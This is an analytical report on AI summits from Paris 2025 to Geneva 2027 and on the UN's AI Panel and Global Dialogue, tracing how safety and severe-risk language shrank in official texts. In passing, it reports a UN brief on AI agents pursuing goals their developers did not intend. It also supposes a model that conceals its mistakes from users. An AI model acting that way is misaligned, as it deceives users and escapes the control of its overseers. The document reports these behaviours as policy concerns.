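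On sustainability, the signatories noted that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time, and they welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. On work, they supported a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, training and working conditions. They did not promise to retrain workers or to consult unions before introducing AI, although Bouverot had praised Germany for talking to unions about such changes.

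The signatories deferred to the United Nations on governance, reaffirming their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI and a scientific panel there and to avoid duplicating existing work. They also wanted to avoid concentration in AI markets, which matters to countries that buy their AI from a few American firms.

Severe risks are missing. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity".

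| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No mention |
| Misuse | A cause of substantial risk, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | No mention |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No mention |
| False or deceptive content | One of several everyday risks | The only danger called a risk |
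| Further work on safety | Shared research on frontier risks, and national policies based on it | Continued work on transparency, and a note of earlier voluntary commitments |

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* judged that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is a slight overstatement, since the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety and listed safety among the questions for global reflection. But they did not commit to any action on dangerous models. A smaller group raised loss of control again in the Paris Call of November 2026.

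At least 22 of the 28 countries at Bletchley also signed in Paris. They had signed a warning about catastrophe and then, 15 months later, a text without one. Most were probably willing to sign any reasonable text the host proposed, since 22 governments are unlikely to have changed their minds about the danger in that time, especially as models had become much more capable. This is a reason not to treat either signature as strong evidence of a government's views.

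### The number of signatories

Published counts of the signatories differ because the French presidency released more than one list. The first, in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. Estonia appears twice, and 15 entries are organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A revised list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) adds Cambodia and keeps only two of the organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories, 58 of them countries.

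Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 61 countries and the same two organisations. The final number of signatories is probably 63, if three countries joined late, but only 58 of the countries can be checked by name.

Besides the United States and the United Kingdom, four Bletchley countries are missing from the list of 58 signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that several other Bletchley countries refused to sign, but a missing name does not prove a refusal, because the government may have been absent or undecided.

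### The American refusal

The United States gave no formal reasons for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted, so the best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. Near the start, he said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and that he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

Vance made four points. He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship. Finally, he said the administration would follow a "pro-worker" path, in which AI made people more productive and never replaced them.

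Vance aimed much of his speech at Europe. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and to the cost for small firms of complying with the EU's data-protection law. He also warned governments that AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. China signed the statement. Macron replied in a closing address that he too wanted less red tape, but that AI needed rules if people were to trust it.

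These views fit CSIS's account of the refusal, in which American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The contact groups had done most of their work while Joe Biden was president, and Donald Trump took office three weeks before the summit. If the new administration asked France to remove those references, it failed. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" were in the title of the 7 February draft and remained in the final title. France evidently preferred keeping its own themes to getting an American signature. A host less interested in being seen as an independent AI power might have chosen differently.

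### The British refusal

A British government spokesperson said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Asked whether Britain was following Washington, Downing Street replied, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, and added that the UK had agreed with much of the declaration.

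The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify what the UK government disagreed with. The government's explanation was thin, as officials did not specify which questions about security they had wanted the text to answer. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted, was not very clear in practical terms either.

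Still, Britain's other decisions support its account. At the same summit it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, which suggests it did not share Washington's reported dislike of environmental language. Within days it also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain may have found it easier to refuse because it wanted to avoid embarrassing the new American administration, but there is no good evidence that this was the reason.

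France could not have satisfied both the US and the UK with the same edit. Adding a paragraph on AI-assisted cyberattacks might have persuaded the UK to sign, but the language the US reportedly objected to would have remained. Three weeks earlier, Dennis and colleagues had also advised making security a core item, but their aim was to keep the US engaged.

### A missed opportunity or a wider meeting

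Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that France had ignored the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

The critics' most convincing point is that the summit did not follow up on the safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul. The organisers had promised in the press kit to take stock of these commitments, but RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the programme had no follow-up from those companies. According to CSIS, companies that had published their safety frameworks used the stage to present new products instead. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* points out that the organisers also left the first full *International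 AI Safety Report* to a side event. A single session on the frameworks would have taken little from the other four themes, so the broad agenda does not explain its absence. The organisers' attitude might explain it, as banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

Others welcomed the change in emphasis. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that governments should focus on real risks instead of existential ones, and its examples of real risks included chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the Paris statement does not mention those risks either, so it is a poor example of the policy the article recommends.

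The case for wider participation is stronger. According to the press kit, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. In a speech published as the United Nations' *Great Power, Greater Responsibility* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and welcomed the public-interest foundation. Trade unions were also represented this time. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Christy Hoffman, head of the global union federation UNI, had prepared remarks warning that AI could displace many millions within five years.

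Wider participation did not clearly lead to wider cooperation. Rob Reich, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, saw a shift from risk and safety to "AI opportunity and national self-interest". The result was mixed by the standards that Dennis and colleagues had set in January. China signed again and the United States sent its vice president, but the summit did not review past commitments, and the statement's list of upcoming AI meetings omits the next summit in the series. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits.

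### The public-interest projects

The organisers wanted people to judge the summit by its projects. The largest was the public-interest foundation behind the platform. The foundation was to pay for open-source tools and databases, and the chair of the French parliamentary hearing cited a budget of €2.5 billion over five years. France also launched a coalition for sustainable AI, which leading companies joined. The coalition aimed to measure AI's environmental effects and promote more efficient models and hardware.

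All of these were launches, and the Paris statement contains no budget for the foundation, no deadline for the energy or jobs observatories, and no date by which the founding countries would report on their progress. The Seoul commitments had a due date, so outsiders could tell who had missed it. Guterres called the foundation "an important contribution", but its founders had so far produced only a plan.

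## New Delhi, February 2026: a summit organised around development

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced at the Paris summit that India would host the next one. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from two Swiss ministries that hoped to host a later summit, describes an informal process for choosing hosts involving "a kind of troika" of the previous, current and next hosts.

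The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 and was the first in the series held in a developing country. Earlier summits were invitation-only, but India admitted the public and added a trade fair. About 1,000 people had attended the Paris summit. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance in New Delhi at 300,000, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants.

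### Three sutras and seven chakras

The organisers arranged the programme under three guiding principles, which they called sutras: People, Planet and Progress. Below these were seven themes, called chakras after the energy centres of the body in Indian tradition. Each chakra had its own working group, and more than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to NDTV's *What Are 7 Chakras Of India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

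The groups produced platforms, principles and handbooks for governments to use. The final text lists ten of these products (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

| Theme | Products listed in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
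| Safe and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, and a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adopting AI |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling workers, and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |

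Five of the seven themes are about spreading the benefits of AI or preparing people to use it. Safety has one theme to itself, a little more than it had in Paris.

### What happened to the word "safety"

Brazil and Japan co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a presentation by the Brazilian research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, describes the group's focus as international risk governance, standards and evaluation. It adds that Brazil was trying to extend the discussion of safety to include development and sovereignty.

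The group's collection of tools was meant to cover model evaluations and ways to reduce bias. Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, insisted that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). Singh cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that the risks were real.

Little of this reached the declaration. The collection that the Brazilian presentation calls the AI Safety Commons is the Trusted AI Commons in the declaration. The group's title began with "Safe", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh had described the group's second product as a "global governance framework for AI", but the declaration that governments endorsed mentions only a "voluntary guidance note".

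The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Even the Paris statement had named one risk, to the integrity of information. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, found a cautious tone on dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither misinformation nor pathogens. The governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

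### India's case for "impact"

Singh told Transformer that the summit had three goals. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". The summit would also widen access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, particularly for developing countries.

The organisers also described exclusion as a danger. In their account of the human capital theme, quoted in Data Privacy Brasil's *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto da IA de 2026* (2026), they warned that fragmented policies, missing standards for AI literacy and too little investment in workers threatened to deepen an "AI divide". This comes close to calling lack of access a harm in itself. If a rural clinic has no radiologist and can't get a program that could find tuberculosis on its X-rays, a patient whose disease goes unnoticed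 there is no better off than one whose disease a faulty program misses.

That is a good reason to add access to an agenda, but not to remove severe risks from it. A pandemic started with the help of AI would also reach countries that never had access to the technology, and many of them would be badly equipped to respond.

Singh had another reason for giving severe risks less attention, telling Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risks are small, because the governments at Bletchley were worried about models that did not exist yet. Transformer also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

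India's complaint about who takes part in these discussions is stronger. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance, a South African organisation, told Transformer that mainstream debates on AI safety had not adequately included expertise from the Global South. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called this a flaw in the field.

India, like France, also had commercial motives. The government expected more than $200 billion in investment over two years, and Outlook Business's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) reported pledges of over $250 billion for infrastructure alone.

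### A finished text in search of signatures

Governments had little time to negotiate the declaration. According to a document dated 15 January in the Austrian Parliament's database, the European Commission still only planned to begin discussing a text. By 10 February there was a revised draft, included in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It differs from the final version only in the list of endorsers and small corrections of spelling and grammar. EU officials circulated the text for endorsement three days later, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

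The leaders who flew to New Delhi therefore only had to decide whether to sign the statement. India delayed publication by a day, to Saturday 21 February. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) quotes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying "We are just trying to maximise the number." The statement had more than 70 signatories on the Friday, and Vaishnaw hoped to pass 80.

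AFP reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, had joined the New Delhi Declaration. Vaishnaw gave the same number, plus two international organisations, in the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. The final list therefore has 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

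Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel.

### Why the United States could endorse it

The United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, and it still opposed global governance of AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said in New Delhi. Brookings sees the US endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

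The wording supports this reading. "Voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages. The governments promised to respect national sovereignty, praised "industry-led voluntary measures", and asked for policy that would "enable innovation".

India had also left out the language that American officials reportedly disliked in Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations, diversity, sustainability or the climate, and it treats energy as a matter of efficiency. One working group was called "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the declaration's corresponding section is headed "Access for Social Empowerment". The revised draft already used this heading and had replaced "Safe" with "Secure". India may have made both changes to win over the United States, although other delegations could also have asked for them.

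The subject also suited the United States, which sells most AI and so benefits from a declaration in favour of spreading it as widely as possible. Kratsios used the summit to offer American chips, cloud services and models to countries that wanted more control over their own AI, and the administration promoted a programme to finance such exports. On the Friday, the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

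Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". That may have been so, but Cuba and China also endorsed the text, and they had no reason to please American companies. A simpler explanation for the number of endorsements is that the declaration required nothing of the countries that gave them.

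Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance and contains almost nothing on national security, so those reasons now look weaker.

### What governments and companies agreed to do

None of the ten products creates an obligation. The governments "take note of" most of them and "recognize" the rest, and in UN practice "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The governments set no budget or deadline for any of the products and named no body to run them. A government can endorse the charter on access to AI resources without sharing any computing power, or recognise the Trusted AI Commons without using it to test a model.

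Companies made voluntary pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes one pledge under which organisations and governments would develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures. Participants can choose their own tools and methods.

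This pledge could do more for safety than its title suggests, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developer tested less. But the pledge is about how well AI systems work for their users, and it includes nothing like the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot adequately reduce.

Singh had also hoped that frontier companies would give governments data on how people use their models, so that officials could plan retraining. A week before the summit, Singh still called this a "work in progress".

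### Whether the agenda was too wide

Before the summit, Transformer predicted that the event's lack of focus would make concrete results unlikely. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises discussions on international governance, worried that the summit's breadth would dilute what had begun at Bletchley. Miailhe said a good consultant would advise the organisers to "push one thing, maybe two" rather than seven chakras.

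The prediction about results was right. The summit produced ten voluntary documents and platforms, and because they have no deadlines, it is hard to hold a government responsible if they go unused. Switzerland, the next host, does not appear to have taken them up either, since the plans it published in August 2026 do not mention any of them. The investment pledges are much larger, but companies were already competing to build data centres, and a pledge does not guarantee that one will be built.

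Stuart Russell was kinder, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build binding law on them.

India wanted as many endorsers as possible, including the United States, and this probably weakened the text more than the breadth of the agenda did. The agenda is a less convincing explanation for the weak results because if seven themes had been competing for attention, some would probably have done better than others. Every group ended up with something voluntary, including the safety group, which had a fairly narrow subject and two experienced governments as chairs. The Seoul summit had three themes, and companies there still accepted a deadline.

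Having many participants is also a different problem from having many subjects. Lucia Velasco, who had argued for keeping advanced AI at the centre of the series, asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries that are far from developing such systems. Velasco and colleagues had proposed two tracks, one for a core group of leading countries and companies to address the safety of advanced AI and a broader one for the public interest. Cutting the chakras from seven to one would not have met Velasco's objection, because about 90 delegations would still have attended.

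### Safety and ethics at the side events

Many people working on safety or ethics met outside the main programme. Alanoca and Okolo name four such gatherings: AI Safety Connect, the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, the Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance, and the Global South AI Research Colloquium. They observe that these events have become more formal as the official summits have moved away from safety and ethics. Adams and three partner organisations also planned to launch a research network on AI safety in the Global South during the summit.

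Safety still came up during the week. Yoshua Bengio presented the second *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi, and Brookings describes discussions on how to test models that have become too capable for existing benchmarks.

But civil-society groups had less access to powerful attendees. Alanoca and Okolo report that the organisers kept them out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, criticised this on a panel that the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Nelson also pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

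The move to side events probably made no difference to the declaration, because its wording was fixed six days before the summit opened. To change the text, a group had to reach the working groups or a friendly government by January. But the groups did lose the chance to question ministers and chief executives in front of an audience that week. Alanoca and Okolo cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who played down AI's energy use by remarking that training a human takes a lot of energy too. They argue that such comparisons go unchallenged when civil society is absent.

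Separate events have one advantage over a place on the official programme, because the next host can't cancel them. The participatory AI symposium will meet again alongside the Geneva summit, according to SSRC's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. A safety group with its own meeting can discuss loss of control every year, whatever the host prefers, but it can't make any government listen.

### Plans for Geneva in 2027

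Switzerland had told other governments at Bletchley that it wanted to host a summit. Its president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would hold the 2027 meeting, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

The Swiss ministries had set out their aims in June 2025. They wanted to showcase Swiss AI research, act as a bridge between rival powers, promote AI as a public good in the service of international law, and encourage Swiss companies to use AI. They also wanted to protect Geneva's position, because they believed UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy to New York. They mentioned discrimination, opaque decisions and the misuse of personal data, but their list of aims did not include preventing loss of control or AI-assisted attacks.

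Consultation for the Geneva summit began early. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) describes an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 and an open call for written submissions. The organisers sent a summary to the Swiss government less than two weeks later. The government has since approved a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva, including a November conference on how countries such as Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI.

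After summits named for "safety", "action" and "impact", the Swiss chose a title without a theme, the Geneva AI Summit. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) reported that officials wanted a name that suggested inclusivity and neutrality. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority reintroduces the word "safe" but does not specify which dangers it covers. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, said in July that Switzerland would also stress the participation of developing countries.

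The budget may also affect the agenda. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs, while the ministries believe Britain spent about 43 million on Bletchley. The ministries had concluded that with so little money they should concentrate on the core meeting and leave the surrounding programme to others, such as the UN's telecommunications agency, which holds its own AI conference in Geneva the same week. Cantons, companies, foundations and universities are paying part of the cost, and the government has promised that sponsors will have no influence on the official agenda.

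Some Swiss politicians want a narrower focus. In October, Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that members of parliament from every political group were calling for the summit to centre on global AI risks. One member, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wants Geneva to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, also calls for independent testing, since developers still largely check their own models. The government has recommended that parliament accept a cross-party motion demanding a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. The government can still change the agenda, because it deliberately kept the two priorities open enough to allow for new developments in AI.

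## The United Nations, 2024 to 2026: a scope negotiated by all member states

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted four main texts on AI without a vote. In the last one, the member states set the topics for a yearly UN meeting on AI governance.

### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States led the first resolution, in March 2024. Its title linked "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to sustainable development, and it treated most dangers as threats to development, equality and human rights. In July the members adopted a resolution led by China on capacity building. Each country supported the other's resolution and gave up little by doing so, because neither was binding.

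In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future that also covers internet access, data and human rights online. In it they decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. An advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended both. China worked on the Compact with the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), China promoted state-centred governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference in the talks.

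The members left the details of the two new bodies to a separate negotiation. The Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead it, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

### How the list of subjects grew

The ambassadors began with an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which proposed that the Panel assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and impacts, look for emerging developments, and give "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies. The Dialogue would deal with cooperation, capacity building, the Sustainable Development Goals, human rights and interoperability (making different countries' rules work together), but would have no task on safety.

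The first full text, the zero draft of 19 March, did not mention safety either. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the draft's main paragraphs with its own comments. Safety first appeared in May, in the first revision. According to the summary in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Dialogue's tasks include strengthening "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems". The three adjectives match the title of the American resolution, so delegations were probably reusing agreed language. The phrase is broad enough to cover both a faulty hospital program and a model that evades human control.

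The United Nations published the second revision of *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) on 4 June, the third on 24 June and the fourth on 17 July. The adopted text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Text, 2025 | Subjects of the Dialogue | Planned written result |
|---|---|---|
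| Outline, 28 February | Cooperation, capacity building, development goals, human rights, interoperability | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Adds linguistic and cultural diversity | A summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | Adds safe AI, the digital divide, transparency and human oversight | An Assembly declaration on AI governance |
| Second revision, 4 June | Reduces capacity building to the words "capacity gaps" | A chapter in the later review of the Compact |
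| Third revision, 24 June | Expands capacity building to include computing power and skills, and adds open-source software, data and models | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | No change | A negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | No change | "Common understandings" on priority areas |

The final list has seven subjects: safe AI, capacity gaps, the social and other implications of AI, interoperability, human rights, transparency and oversight, and open-source development. Member states wrote that discussions should help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides, "including with regard to" these subjects. The purpose of the Dialogue is therefore development, and safety is one of the subjects that serve it.

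The Panel's list shrank while the Dialogue's grew. By the second revision, the zero draft's horizon scanning, early warnings, assessment of capabilities and reference to "model biases" were gone. The International Chamber of Commerce had asked what "model biases" meant and proposed wording without the term. It had also asked negotiators to make clear that the Panel would not do new research, and the final text limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". A request from business to include intellectual property failed.

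Removing the early warnings could have weakened the Panel's work on severe risks, because a yearly report can easily miss a model released a month later. But member states let the Panel write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". It used that discretion in September 2026 for a brief describing the risk that AI agents pursue goals their developers did not intend, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

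### Who asked for the changes

The expansion of capacity building probably came from the G77 and China, for whom Kenya negotiated. In mid-June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the group could not support the draft at the time, which had cut capacity building to two words. The group wanted more help for developing countries and a leading role for governments. The longer passage appeared a week later. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the group said in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) that its flexibility had never extended to its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity building. The timing is consistent with the group's influence, although other delegations may have asked for the same thing. It is less clear who wanted open-source AI on the list. Its inclusion would suit both Chinese developers and countries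 that cannot afford to train their own models.

Governments had settled the seven subjects by 24 June, but the planned written outcome changed in every draft. The G77 and China wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue". The International Chamber of Commerce preferred a meeting for exchanging experience rather than negotiating wording. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the idea of a resolution on AI governance was contentious. Governments could apparently accept nearly any subject as long as discussing it did not lead to a text that might later constrain them.

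Costa Rica's ambassador, Chan Valverde (2025), sent the fourth revision with a letter placing it under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day, meaning that it would count as agreed if nobody objected before then. The text still changed again. The fourth revision had provided for intergovernmental "negotiations" on a declaration, while the adopted resolution provides only for "consultations" on common understandings.

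Companies, researchers and civil society had little part in the negotiations. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, complains that they were invited only twice in eight months. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* supports this, listing two sessions for stakeholders and 12 for governments by mid-June. Stakeholders could also send written comments in February.

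The members also disagreed about who should choose the experts. Rahimi-Midani reports that Iran wanted the selection to remain "firmly under the authority of Member States". The first revision would have given the task to an independent committee. In the final version, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, which stops American and Chinese scientists from dominating the Panel but also excludes many of the people who know frontier models best.

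### Why military AI is excluded

The restriction to civilian AI became stricter as the talks went on. The second revision mentioned it only in describing the Global Digital Compact. In the third, the negotiators applied it to the resolution itself, and in the fourth they extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Every delegation already knew the restriction from the American resolution of 2024. Military powers are unlikely to have wanted a UN panel to study their weapons, and negotiations that covered those weapons might never have finished.

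Global Partners Digital warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The final wording is less restrictive because it excludes AI by its use ("for military purposes") rather than by type of model. The Panel can therefore study a general-purpose model that an army also uses.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. Its expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) listed the group's final session for September 2026.

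The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have a wider scope that also includes intelligence, planning and advice to commanders. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. The summits are host-led, their texts are voluntary, and the strongest military powers can stay out. China did not endorse the South Korean text, and neither China nor the United States signed the Spanish one.

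Suppose a company sells the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry. The UN Panel can report that the model sometimes conceals its mistakes from users, but it cannot examine what happens when officers use the model to draw up a list of targets. The talks on autonomous weapons would mostly not cover this case either, because a person approves each attack. A REAIM summit could discuss it but could not make the ministry answer questions. None of the three is responsible for investigating loss of control over a model that a government has trained in secret.

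Guterres acknowledged the problem in the opening session in Geneva. "The global dialogue is about civilian AI", he told delegates, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. "But AI does not respect that line." He then called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a subject that the Dialogue's terms excluded.

### Choosing the themes for Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the yearly AI conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. Under the resolution, they were to "identify the main topics", so they could have picked two or three of the seven subjects.

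They kept the agenda broad, arranging the meeting around four themes after consultations that began in January and about 1,600 written contributions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists AI's social and economic implications, the AI divide and safe AI among the themes. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) also mentions sessions on international cooperation and human oversight. Combining subjects offended nobody, but a delegate interested in loss of control could raise it only in part of one theme.

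Some advisers had hoped for a more specific agenda. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* recommended preparing a framework with annexes that governments could negotiate and implement, instead of another declaration of principles. The framework would have combined shared evaluation of frontier models with wider access to AI and better coordination of national rules. This agenda was also broad, but it specified what governments should produce under each heading.

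The high-level session was titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists two hours of it for governments and one for other participants. If each of the more than 60 ministers who came to Geneva had spoken in the governments' two hours, they would have averaged less than two minutes each. The sessions on AI's opportunities and on the AI divide ran at the same time, which probably made it hard for small delegations to attend both.

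Outsiders had a larger role than in the negotiations. They could apply to co-chair thematic sessions with governments, although the United Nations asked for senior representatives. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-chaired a session on the second day. She named Guterres's appeal for common standards for frontier systems as one of two moments that stood out, according to a United Nations transcript.

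### Severe risks at the Dialogue

In his speech, Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities. Under safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks. He then spent much longer on children, and proposed a pledge under which companies would test systems for child safety before releasing them, prevent sexual images of children and connect a child in distress to human help. Both proposals concern safety, but the pledge gave companies specific things to do, while governments still had to work out what the baselines should be.

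The Panel presented a preliminary report on the same day. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) lists some of the report's concerns, including sexual abuse material made with AI, the environmental cost of data centres and the lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous agents. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist best known for work on disinformation. In interviews published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa warned of an "information Armageddon", in which people can no longer tell fact from fiction.

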